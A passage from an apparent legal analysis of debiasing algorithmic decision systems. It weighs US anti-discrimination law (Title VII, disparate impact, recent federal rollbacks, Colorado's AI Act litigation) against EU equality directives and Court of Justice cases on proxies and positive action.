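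A fairness constraint does not easily meet these conditions. The employer would have to show a clear imbalance in jobs that were traditionally segregated and have a plan to eventually remove the constraint. The Court that decided *Weber* also viewed racial preferences differently from today's Court, and employers have had more reason to doubt the precedent since the Harvard decision.

Ho and Xiang see a similar problem for public bodies. They expect courts to treat debiasing as "algorithmic affirmative action", and they look to government contracting cases for a justification.

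Kim replies that these scholars start in the wrong place. Before looking for a defence, they should ask whether a particular method discriminates against anyone. Kim gives several examples of lawful decisions in which people took account of race:

- A federal appeals court held in *Duffy v. Wolle* that an employer may advertise widely to attract more minority and female applicants. A rejected man faced more competition, but the court did not count that as a legal harm.
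- Texas offered university places to the top tenth of every high school class, because its schools were segregated enough for this to increase the number of Black and Hispanic students. The Supreme Court showed no concern about the plan.
- In 2000, a federal trial court let the census ask about race and distinguished between collecting such data and using it to classify people.

Many repairs to a model are more like these cases than like a quota. Suppose a company finds that supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. If it drops those evaluations from the training data, white applicants lose an advantage, but they had no right to benefit from false information.

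A developer can also change what the model predicts. Kim cites a study of a health model that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. When the researchers changed it to predict chronic conditions instead, it worked about as well and the racial disparity shrank substantially. Developers need data on race to find such a fault, but the repaired model applies the same standard to everyone.

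Kim finds some support in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the first major affirmative action case. Justice Powell wrote in a footnote that if a university considered race only to correct known errors in predicting academic performance, one might argue that it gave no preference at all. This is close to a description of calibration, but it is one sentence in one judge's opinion, and Powell did not say the argument was correct.

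The reply to Bent is convincing for repairs of this kind, but less so for a constraint that forces equal selection rates. Kim accepts that strategies aimed at proportional outcomes probably violate the law. The constitutional half of the argument has also weakened since 2022. Kim relies on a distinction between classifying individuals by race, which triggers strict scrutiny, and pursuing a racial goal by other means, which does not. But in *Callais*, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because "the State's underlying goal was racial". Louisiana had aimed for a numerical target, a Black majority in the district, so the Court did not have to consider a public body that only wants its predictions to be accurate for every group. Agencies can still argue that this aim is different, but they can no longer safely assume that a racial goal will escape strict scrutiny if they avoid racial labels.

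### Using race to choose other traits

Hellman makes a bolder argument about constitutional law, defending the use of race while a model is making decisions. Hellman distinguishes two ways a risk score for criminal defendants could use race.

One way to debias a risk score is to set a different threshold for each race. White defendants might count as high-risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from a score of 8. Hellman accepts that courts would apply strict scrutiny to this and would probably strike it down.

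The other is to use race to decide which facts are relevant. Like Kim, Hellman uses the example of unstable housing. She assumes that it predicts reoffending only among white defendants. A race-blind model has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants without stable housing. A model with two tracks would count housing for white defendants and ignore it for Black ones. Hellman also gives the example of a social network that treats unusual names as a sign of a fake account. Such names are common among Native Americans, so the rule locks out real people unless it takes group membership into account.

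Hellman supports the two-track model with two analogies. The first is the census, which collects data on race that later affect voting districts and public spending. A trial court did not apply strict scrutiny to it, and Hellman infers that a racial classification is suspect only if it directly affects people. The second is a police search for a Black suspect based on a witness's description. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta*, an appeals court accepted such a search because the police relied on the witness and did not assume that Black people are more likely to commit crimes. Hellman infers that the law restricts generalisations about racial groups, and that "unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants" is a generalisation about housing rather than about race.

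The census analogy is the weaker one, because no decision about a person depends on their census form, whereas a risk score can determine whether someone goes to jail that day. The suspect analogy is weak because a witness describes one person who committed one crime, while the two-track model is based on the claim that housing works differently for members of each race in general. A judge could easily call that a generalisation about a racial group. A white defendant and a Black defendant with identical files would also get different scores, which anti-classification forbids. Hellman acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either analogy and that the doctrine may not have a consistent rationale.

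In hiring, Title VII's ban on adjusted test scores is a further obstacle. Bent's hypothetical city does what Hellman recommends when it gives the written exam more weight for white candidates, but the ban makes this illegal. Two tracks are therefore more plausible for a parole board, or for an employer whose model does not count as a test, than for an employer who sets exams.

Hellman's argument also does not cover the lender with 200 identical files. That lender has no other trait whose weight could depend on sex, so its model must generalise directly about women and men. Kim expects close legal scrutiny of a model that relies solely on race. So even the scholars who think the law allows the most use of protected attributes offer little help in the simplest case, where only information about sex would correct the error.

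### Could a rejected applicant prove the cause?

A plaintiff under Title VII has to connect the protected attribute to the rejection. One way is to show that the attribute was a "but-for" cause, meaning that the result would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch suggested a test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

The simplest test would be to change the applicant's race in the data and run the model again. This works for a model that receives race as an input, but not for one that used race only in training, because the finished model has no race input to change.

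Bent proposes a different comparison, in which the plaintiff's experts switch off the fairness constraint, retrain the model on the same data and compare the results. If the unconstrained model would have hired the plaintiff, that is strong evidence that the plaintiff was rejected because of the constraint. Lipton and colleagues made such a comparison in their admissions experiment. It could have given a court a list of everyone who lost a place because of the constraint, including some of the women it was supposed to help.

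Kim objects that the unconstrained model is not a natural baseline. Developers choose the data, the features and the type of model, and each choice changes who gets accepted. Researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else surprisingly often. Nobody can say which of many possible models the company would have used if the developer had never considered race. The constraint only changed an applicant's odds, as wider advertising did in *Duffy*.

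The strength of this objection depends on how stable the plaintiff's result would have been. Suppose experts retrain the unconstrained model 100 times on slightly different samples of the data. If 97 of those models would have selected a man for an interview when the constrained model rejected him, the lack of a single baseline hardly helps the employer, but if only 52 would have selected him, he can't show much. The employer's own records may also supply a baseline. A team that built a model, measured a disparity and then added a constraint has the earlier model on file, and the plaintiff can ask whether that model would have selected him.

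Title VII also lets plaintiffs win by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed, which is easier than proving but-for causation. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway limits what the plaintiff can recover but is still liable. Uncertainty about the baseline is therefore a weaker defense to a motivating-factor claim than to a but-for claim. Against a motivating-factor claim, the employer has to rely on Kim's other argument, that removing bias from a process does not treat anyone worse because of race. Plaintiffs in age discrimination cases must prove but-for causation, so the missing baseline helps employers more there.

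Most plaintiffs would first have trouble getting evidence. Rejected applicants usually do not know that a model had a fairness constraint, and they cannot see the code or training data until a court orders the employer to hand them over.

### Auditing, choosing, penalising and setting thresholds

Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a model that does not use their sex as an input. The employer could still use data on sex in four ways, which the table lists in order of increasing legal risk. The table also shows how far each risk assessment rests on decided cases.

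| Use | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the scores for men and women | Lawful | Court decisions about data collection and recruitment, though none about models |
| Picking the fairer of two finished models before using either | Probably lawful for employers, less certain for public bodies | Statements in *Ricci*, and analogy |
| Adding a fairness penalty in training | Uncertain | Scholarly argument |
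| Setting different thresholds for men and women | Unlawful if the scores count as test results, and very risky otherwise | The text of Title VII, and constitutional cases on racial classifications |

An audit changes nobody's score, so no applicant is treated worse because of sex or race. The census ruling supports this for public bodies, as does Justice Kennedy's opinion in a 2007 case on school places. He listed tracking pupils' performance by race among the steps unlikely to trigger strict scrutiny. Both authorities carry limited weight, because the census ruling came from a trial court and Kennedy, who has since left the Court, was writing only for himself. But collecting data on race is so common, and successful challenges so rare, that the conclusion is fairly safe.

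Suppose the employer has built two equally accurate models. One would select 50% of men and 30% of women for interviews, and the other 46% of men and 38% of women. If the employer picks the second before anyone applies, it is designing a fair process in advance, which *Ricci* allows, and no applicant has a claim to the first model. But if it scores 500 real applicants with the first model, tells the successful ones, dislikes the result and switches, it would be taking interviews away from identifiable people because of the sex of those who passed, much as New Haven did with promotions. Applicants who had not been told their results and had done nothing to prepare would have a weaker case.

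The precedents conflict on whether a public body may choose a model for its racial results. Texas chose a neutral admissions rule because of its effect on minority students, and the Supreme Court did not object. In *Callais*, the Court discussed a process much like model selection, in which a computer produces many voting maps without using race and people then compare them. If a state's own criteria yield many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all for no legitimate reason, a court may infer racial motives. So a challenger may compare finished maps by race, although race must play no part in drawing them. The Court did not say that a state may pick a map for its racial balance, and its objection to Louisiana's racial goal suggests that doing so would be risky.

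Scholars disagree most about the training penalty. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach argue in *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) that methods that use the attribute only in training reduce bias and still comply with Title VII, because they resemble the auditing that the law already accepts. Some vendors of hiring software advertise that they use such methods. Unlike an audit, however, the penalty is meant to change applicants' scores, and Bent would classify it as disparate treatment. A plaintiff could cite the finding by Lipton and colleagues that such a model can treat men and women differently through traits like hair length.

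Kim's middle position is more useful to a developer than either of the other two. Kim considers a method easier to defend the more its designers can explain what was wrong with the original model, and harder the more it aims at proportional results for their own sake. By that standard, the reason for a method matters as much as the mathematics. An employer who reweighs its records because past managers demonstrably underrated women is correcting an error, while one who applies the same weights only to bring the selection rates together is closer to racial or sexual balancing. No court has adopted this standard, so a developer who follows it has a good argument but no assurance of winning.

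Setting different thresholds for different groups is the one method that all these scholars regard as legally dangerous. If the employer invites men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 65, it is using different cut-offs by sex, which Title VII expressly forbids for employment tests. A public body that did the same by race would face strict scrutiny. Lenders have no equivalent clause about test scores, but a man refused credit at a score that would have got a woman a loan can argue that the lender treated him worse because of his sex. He could prove it from the lender's own rule, without retraining any model.

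## The American duty to avoid unequal outcomes, and its retreat

US law can hold an employer liable for unequal results as well as for how it treats each applicant. An employer that leaves its model alone for fear of a claim from a rejected man therefore still risks liability if the model produces a disparity. Federal agencies have been abandoning liability for unequal results since 2025. In 2026 the Justice Department argued in court that a duty to avoid such results itself causes racial discrimination.

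### *Griggs* and the three-step test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electricity company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the jobs, and both kept out more Black than white workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it read Title VII as a law about "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The finding about intent was controversial. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

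The Court later worried that employers would protect themselves with quotas. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of them not white, complained that the company's other jobs went mainly to white people. The Court held that such figures were not enough and that plaintiffs must identify the practice that caused the gap. It also made plaintiffs disprove the employer's business reason. Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

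1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

Suppose a delivery company's software rejects every applicant without a high school diploma. If 60 of 100 white applicants pass and 30 of 100 Black applicants do, the adverse impact ratio is 0.5. The company must then show that the diploma matters to the job, and it loses if drivers without one do just as well. If the diploma does predict good work, the rejected applicants might propose a half-day driving trial that predicts it equally well. If the trial passes 55 of the white applicants and 48 of the Black applicants, the ratio rises to 0.87. A company that refused the trial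 without good reason would probably lose.

### What federal agencies changed

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The order's effect differs from one field to another because an agency can repeal its own rules but cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

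| Field | What agencies did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The Justice Department declared the employment commission's guidelines unconstitutional (June 2026) | The test in Title VII, and workers' right to sue |
| Credit | The consumer finance bureau removed its "effects test" (in force July 2026) | A statute that does not mention disparate impact, and two lawsuits over the change |
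| Housing | The housing department proposed to remove its 2013 rule (January 2026) | A 2015 Supreme Court decision that accepts disparate impact claims |
| Federally funded programmes | The justice and health departments removed disparate impact from their regulations (December 2025 and July 2026) | A statute to which Congress never added disparate impact |

The housing proposal would have the least effect in court. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) describes its 2013 rule as formalising an interpretation of the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court accepted that interpretation in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*, so Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. But victims may get less help from the government. In September 2025 HUD said it would prioritise intentional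 discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

The largest completed change affects lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed the test. The rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*.

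The bureau has a serious textual argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports the bureau's view that the Act neither mentions disparate impact nor contains language about effects. NCLC answers that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted disparate impact liability for 50 years. The dispute matters most for loans unrelated to housing, because mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A platform that makes personal loans, like the one Coots and colleagues audited, now has much less to fear from federal regulators.

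The same rule narrowed a lawful way of using protected attributes in decisions. In a special purpose credit programme, a lender offers credit to people who share a characteristic, such as Black business owners, to reach a group that ordinary lending serves badly. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, age, marital status or receipt of public assistance, under stricter conditions. The new restrictions don't apply to government and non-profit programmes. The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 advice on setting up such programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. A commercial lender that wanted to reach the creditworthy women in the 200-applicant example has therefore lost both a legal incentive to do so and the clearest form of permission.

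The National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs, including SolasAI, which sells software for finding and reducing bias in models, filed the first suit against the rule in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor considers it notable that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule before it took effect on 21 July. The parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, so lenders will work under the new rule at least until then. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second suit, which the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The second suit also challenges a change that makes it harder to sue lenders for discouraging people from applying.

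### The government's new reading of Title VII

Congress wrote the three steps into the employment statute, so the government cannot argue that the statute leaves them out. Instead, on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to read the steps narrowly. The office concluded that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

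This reading would change the result for the delivery company at two steps. The opinion presumes that high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests are job related, so the company would lose only if its diploma rule had no plausible connection with the job. The Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The driving trial would also have to match the diploma rule in cost and other burdens, and checking a diploma is cheaper than watching someone drive for half a day.

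Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They fear that employers will take the opinion as permission to use AI screening tools without validating them against the job.

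The opinion does not bind courts, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive, so an employer that relies on the opinion could still lose to a rejected applicant. But such cases will be harder for applicants to bring without the government's help. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers how to validate a test with an adverse impact, may also be withdrawn. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House.

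In July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement that employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year. Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* quotes the agency's description of the reports as "potentially unconstitutional". Employers could still audit their own models under the proposal, but some might stop collecting the data that an audit needs.

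### Colorado and xAI

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Mekelburg, in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, calls it the first state law of its kind. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, health care and housing, and would have required companies to assess and monitor their systems for bias. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded both a company's tests of its own system for discrimination and efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

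The AI company xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) presents AI systems as instruments of free expression, and much of the case concerns speech. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* also lists claims that the Act was too vague, burdened trade between states and violated the Equal Protection Clause. On equal protection, xAI argued that the Act's diversity exemption wrote discrimination into law.

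The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a broader equal protection argument. It said companies would inevitably find disparities and, fearing liability, would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". "Calibration" here means adjusting results by group, not matching estimated risks to actual ones.

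Three days later a magistrate judge halted enforcement. Colorado and its opponents had asked for the halt together, so the order did not decide whether the Act was constitutional. Under the terms reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The halt also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI.

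Colorado repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The 2024 Act never took effect, as it was due to start on 30 June. Its successor, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, applies from 1 January 2027. The state published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The rules cover matters such as when a system materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. A duty to offer human review puts little pressure on a company to equalise results between groups, so the department's argument applies much less to this part of the new law than it did to the duty of care.

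In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Companies may get more time from the lawsuit than from the state, because xAI can wait until 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction. As of 16 November, the docket showed no ruling and the case remained open.

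### Does avoiding disparities require discrimination?

The department's argument about Colorado resembles the one in the June opinion on employment. It depends on four claims:

1. A company can be liable because its results differ between groups.
2. To escape liability, it has to adjust its results by group.
3. Adjusting results by group discriminates against individuals.
4. The government may not pressure companies to discriminate.

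Few lawyers would defend a law that orders companies to discriminate by race, and most of the disagreement is about whether these laws do so.

Neither Title VII nor the 2024 Act made a disparity unlawful by itself. An employer with a good business reason wins under Title VII unless someone finds an equally effective alternative, and the department's own complaint describes Colorado's duty as assessing the risk of "unlawful differential treatment". The department's best answer is that equalizing outcomes may cost a company less than defending a disparity. Proving that a model is job related can take expert studies and years of litigation, and a company has to judge its own conduct before any court does. The Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that liability based only on a statistical disparity could lead employers and developers to adopt quotas.

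Companies can often reduce a disparity with changes that apply to everyone. Duke Power could have dropped its test for all workers, and the delivery company could give every applicant the driving trial. The 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also banned adjusting test scores by group, so Congress apparently thought employers could manage without such adjustments.

Such changes do not always close the gap. In the admissions data of Lipton and colleagues, only separate thresholds for men and women brought the rates close to equal. If the law required equal rates, a university in that position would have to use such thresholds or lose a good deal of accuracy. The three-step test, however, requires no further change once nobody can find an equally effective alternative. The duty of "reasonable care" in Colorado's 2024 Act had no stopping point this clear, so the department's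 argument was stronger against that Act than it is against Title VII.

The department's Office of Legal Counsel also says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, the delivery company would discriminate against white applicants if it dropped the diploma rule for everyone because the rule excluded Black applicants.

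This goes too far even by the opinion's own reasoning, which keeps a version of the third step. Under that step, a court has reason to suspect discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, so an employer can hardly be guilty of discrimination for adopting that alternative because the disparity is smaller. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court also accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity by race-neutral means. *Callais* gives the department better support, but the state in that case sorted voters by race to reach a numerical goal.

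The former EEOC leaders complain that the opinion offers no evidence of how much pressure companies feel, which is a factual question. The opinion does have one good example, New Haven's cancelled promotion exam, but the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci*, so employers now have a reason to resist the pressure. Fear can also have the opposite effect, and Xiang reports that companies avoid checking their models for bias. The department is therefore wrong that avoiding disparate impact requires treating individuals by race, though it may be right that some nervous companies would do so.

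A critic can also object that, under the diversity exemption, Colorado would have punished a company for one kind of racial preference and excused another, which looks like a racial classification by the state and would trigger strict scrutiny. Colorado's best reply is that the exemption covered only efforts to widen a pool, like the advertising the court allowed in *Duffy*, and that a state exemption cannot excuse anyone from Title VII. Even if the critic is right, a court could strike down the exemption and leave the duty of care in place.

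### State and local rules on bias testing

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants may then cite the result against the employer.

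California encourages employers to test automated systems for bias but does not require it. Under employment regulations that took effect in October 2025, anti-bias testing is relevant evidence in a discrimination claim over an automated system, as are the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response. An employer that finds a large gap and ignores it may therefore be in a weaker position than the fact that it tested would suggest.

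Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected attributes. It does not prescribe a test for discrimination, but an employer can hardly know whether its AI has that effect without comparing groups. Colorado's separate insurance law, passed in 2021, requires insurers to examine whether their data and models discriminate unfairly. Insurers often do not know their customers' race, and in 2023 the state's regulator proposed that life insurers estimate it from names and addresses.

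Some employers will also have to keep collecting the data if the federal reports end. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* notes that Illinois requires companies with 100 or more employees to submit demographic and pay data, and that California, Minnesota and several other places have their own reporting requirements.

These testing rules use race and sex to compare results, but none requires employers to score applicants differently by group. A New York employer whose audit shows a low ratio for women still has to fix the tool within the limits of Title VII, for example by removing a requirement that the job does not need.

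## Direct discrimination and positive action in EU law

EU equality law broadly resembles Title VII, but it treats the use of more proxies as discrimination in itself, and it explicitly permits favouring a disadvantaged group within narrow limits. The main rules are in four directives, which member states must turn into national law. States may protect people more than a directive requires, but not less.

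| Directive | Protected attributes | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, health care, social security, and goods and services, including housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Work |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services |

These directives cover more protected attributes in employment than in other areas. They prohibit a bank from lowering people's credit scores because of their sex or ethnic origin, but not because of their religion or age, although national law may prohibit that.

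### Why the type of discrimination matters

Direct discrimination under the directives depends on a comparison between the victim and someone else in a comparable situation, and the victim does not have to prove intent. There are few defences. An employer may require a particular sex or ethnic origin if the job genuinely depends on it, as some acting roles do, and there is also an exception for positive action. The rules on age are looser, because an employer can justify even direct discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

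Indirect discrimination leaves much more room for justification than direct discrimination. A company can defend its rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that no other method would keep passengers safe. That argument could succeed against a claim of indirect discrimination, but generally not against one of direct discrimination.

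In both kinds of claim, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. This rule helps people rejected by a model they cannot inspect. A court can also take into account a company's refusal to disclose information.

### *Test-Achats* and accurate statistics

Insurers used to charge men and women different prices because, on average, women live longer and have fewer car accidents. The directive on goods and services banned this in principle, but Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where relevant and accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk (JURIST, *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender*, 2011).

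In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down this exception. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court relied on the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the exception lapsed on 21 December 2012. The Court objected that states could keep the exception indefinitely even though the directive aimed for equal prices. It did not find the insurers' statistics wrong. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, describes the ruling as a break with the older view that insurers could use almost any criterion that actuarial evidence supported.

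The lender with 200 identical files would have the same problem if it used applicants' sex, however accurate or well calibrated its estimates were. Lending is a service under the same directive, and the exception the Court struck down covered only insurance and related financial services.

### *CHEZ* and neutral-looking measures

*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) concerned electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company had put every meter in a mostly Roma district on a pylon, six to seven metres above the ground, while in other districts it installed them at 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not check her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her. The company said it wanted to stop people from tampering with meters and connecting to the grid illegally.

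A district is not an ethnic group, and Nikolova herself was not Roma. The Court of Justice nevertheless held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed evidence that pointed towards it:

- The company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
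- In other cases it had asserted that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering.
- It offered no evidence of tampering and called the problem "common knowledge".
- It had treated every resident as a suspect for almost 25 years.

If the Bulgarian court did not find direct discrimination, it would have to consider indirect discrimination. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim, but the company would still have to prove how much tampering there had been and why the risk remained. The company would lose if a less restrictive measure would work, and other electricity companies had reportedly moved their meters back down. Even with no alternative, it would lose if the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim, and the Court thought it probably was.

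In the EU, a practice can be unlawful because it does too much harm, even if the company shows that no alternative would work. The three-step test in Title VII has no equivalent step.

Suppose an insurer's software sends every claim from one district for a fraud check. If managers chose the district because most of its residents are Roma, this is direct discrimination under the reasoning in *CHEZ*, and residents who are not Roma can complain too. If a model picked the district because of confirmed fraud and nobody considered ethnic origin, the insurer has a better chance of arguing that any discrimination is indirect. It would then need evidence that checking every claim from the district is necessary.

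### When a proxy is direct discrimination

The test in *CHEZ* is based on the reason for a measure. Using a criterion can also be direct discrimination because of the criterion's link with a protected attribute, whatever the reason for using it. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is pregnant discriminates by sex, even if the employer's only concern is the cost of maternity leave.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues suggest two questions for finding such links in a model. The first, proxy capacity, is whether one or more features have an "inextricable" link with the attribute. The second, proxy use, is whether those features significantly influenced someone's worse result. The chest X-rays in the study by Ceccon and colleagues revealed patients' sex almost perfectly, which shows proxy capacity but does not show that a model trained on the X-rays uses that information against anyone.

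Courts disagree on how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected attribute for its use to be direct discrimination. In a British case about free swimming for pensioners, women qualified at 60 and men at 65. British courts treat such a rule as direct discrimination because it disadvantages only men. The Court of Justice accepts a looser link. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief is liable to be direct religious discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban also affects people who wear large political symbols.

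| Criterion | Attribute | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| "Husband" or "wife" in the Adult dataset | Sex | Almost certainly, according to Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues |
| District, chosen because most residents are Roma | Ethnic origin | Yes |
| Country of birth on its own | Ethnic origin | No |
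| "Immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" | Ethnic origin | Possibly, depending on a Danish court |

According to ERA, the Academy of European Law, *Jyske Finans* (2017) concerned a credit institution that asked customers born outside Europe's free trade area for extra proof of identity. The Court found that this use of country of birth was not direct discrimination, because a country can have more than one ethnic group.

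Denmark's public housing law targets poor neighbourhoods where more than half of the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", and some tenants there face losing their homes. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the European Court of Justice's press release on its judgment of 18 December 2025, explains that nationality or country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, but that a criterion covering several ethnic groups can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to it. It adds that documents from the drafting of the law may help to prove this link. The case did not involve an algorithm, but by analogy, a developer could not safely assume that a feature is neutral just because it groups many minorities together, and a company's design notes could become evidence.

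A combination of features can also be linked to a protected attribute. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys. Attendance reveals little about a younger applicant's sex, but every applicant above a certain age who attended the school is a man. Machine learning easily finds such combinations. It is unclear how complex a combination courts will accept as an inextricable link.

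These rules can also be used to challenge debiasing. In the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues, a model trained under a constraint to equalise selection rates favoured long hair. Hair length is not inextricably linked to sex, so a short-haired man could not easily establish direct discrimination from that link alone. But he could cite *CHEZ* and argue that the employer introduced the constraint for reasons relating to sex. The employer would then have to show either that the constraint did not treat him less favourably or that it was lawful positive action.

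### What positive action allows

Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states keep or adopt "specific advantages" that help the under-represented sex at work or compensate for career disadvantages. The equality directives permit similar measures for the other protected attributes. Member states do not have to adopt such measures, and some national laws on positive action do not cover private companies.

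The Court of Justice drew the main limits in four cases about women's careers.

| Case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the promotion if women hold fewer than half of the posts at that level | Refused |
| *Marschall* (1997) | An equally qualified woman gets priority unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilt the balance in his favour | Allowed |
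| *Badeck* (2000) | Women receive at least the share of certain academic posts that matches their share of graduates, after an objective assessment of every candidate | Allowed |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets priority over a better qualified man unless the difference is too great | Refused |

In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), two employees of the Bremen parks department were equally qualified to become section manager, and a Bremen rule required the city to choose the woman. The Court objected to this "absolute and unconditional priority" because EU law allowed measures that help women compete, but the rule imposed equal representation directly. In *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule from another German state because it had a saving clause that let a man's individual circumstances outweigh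 the priority for women.

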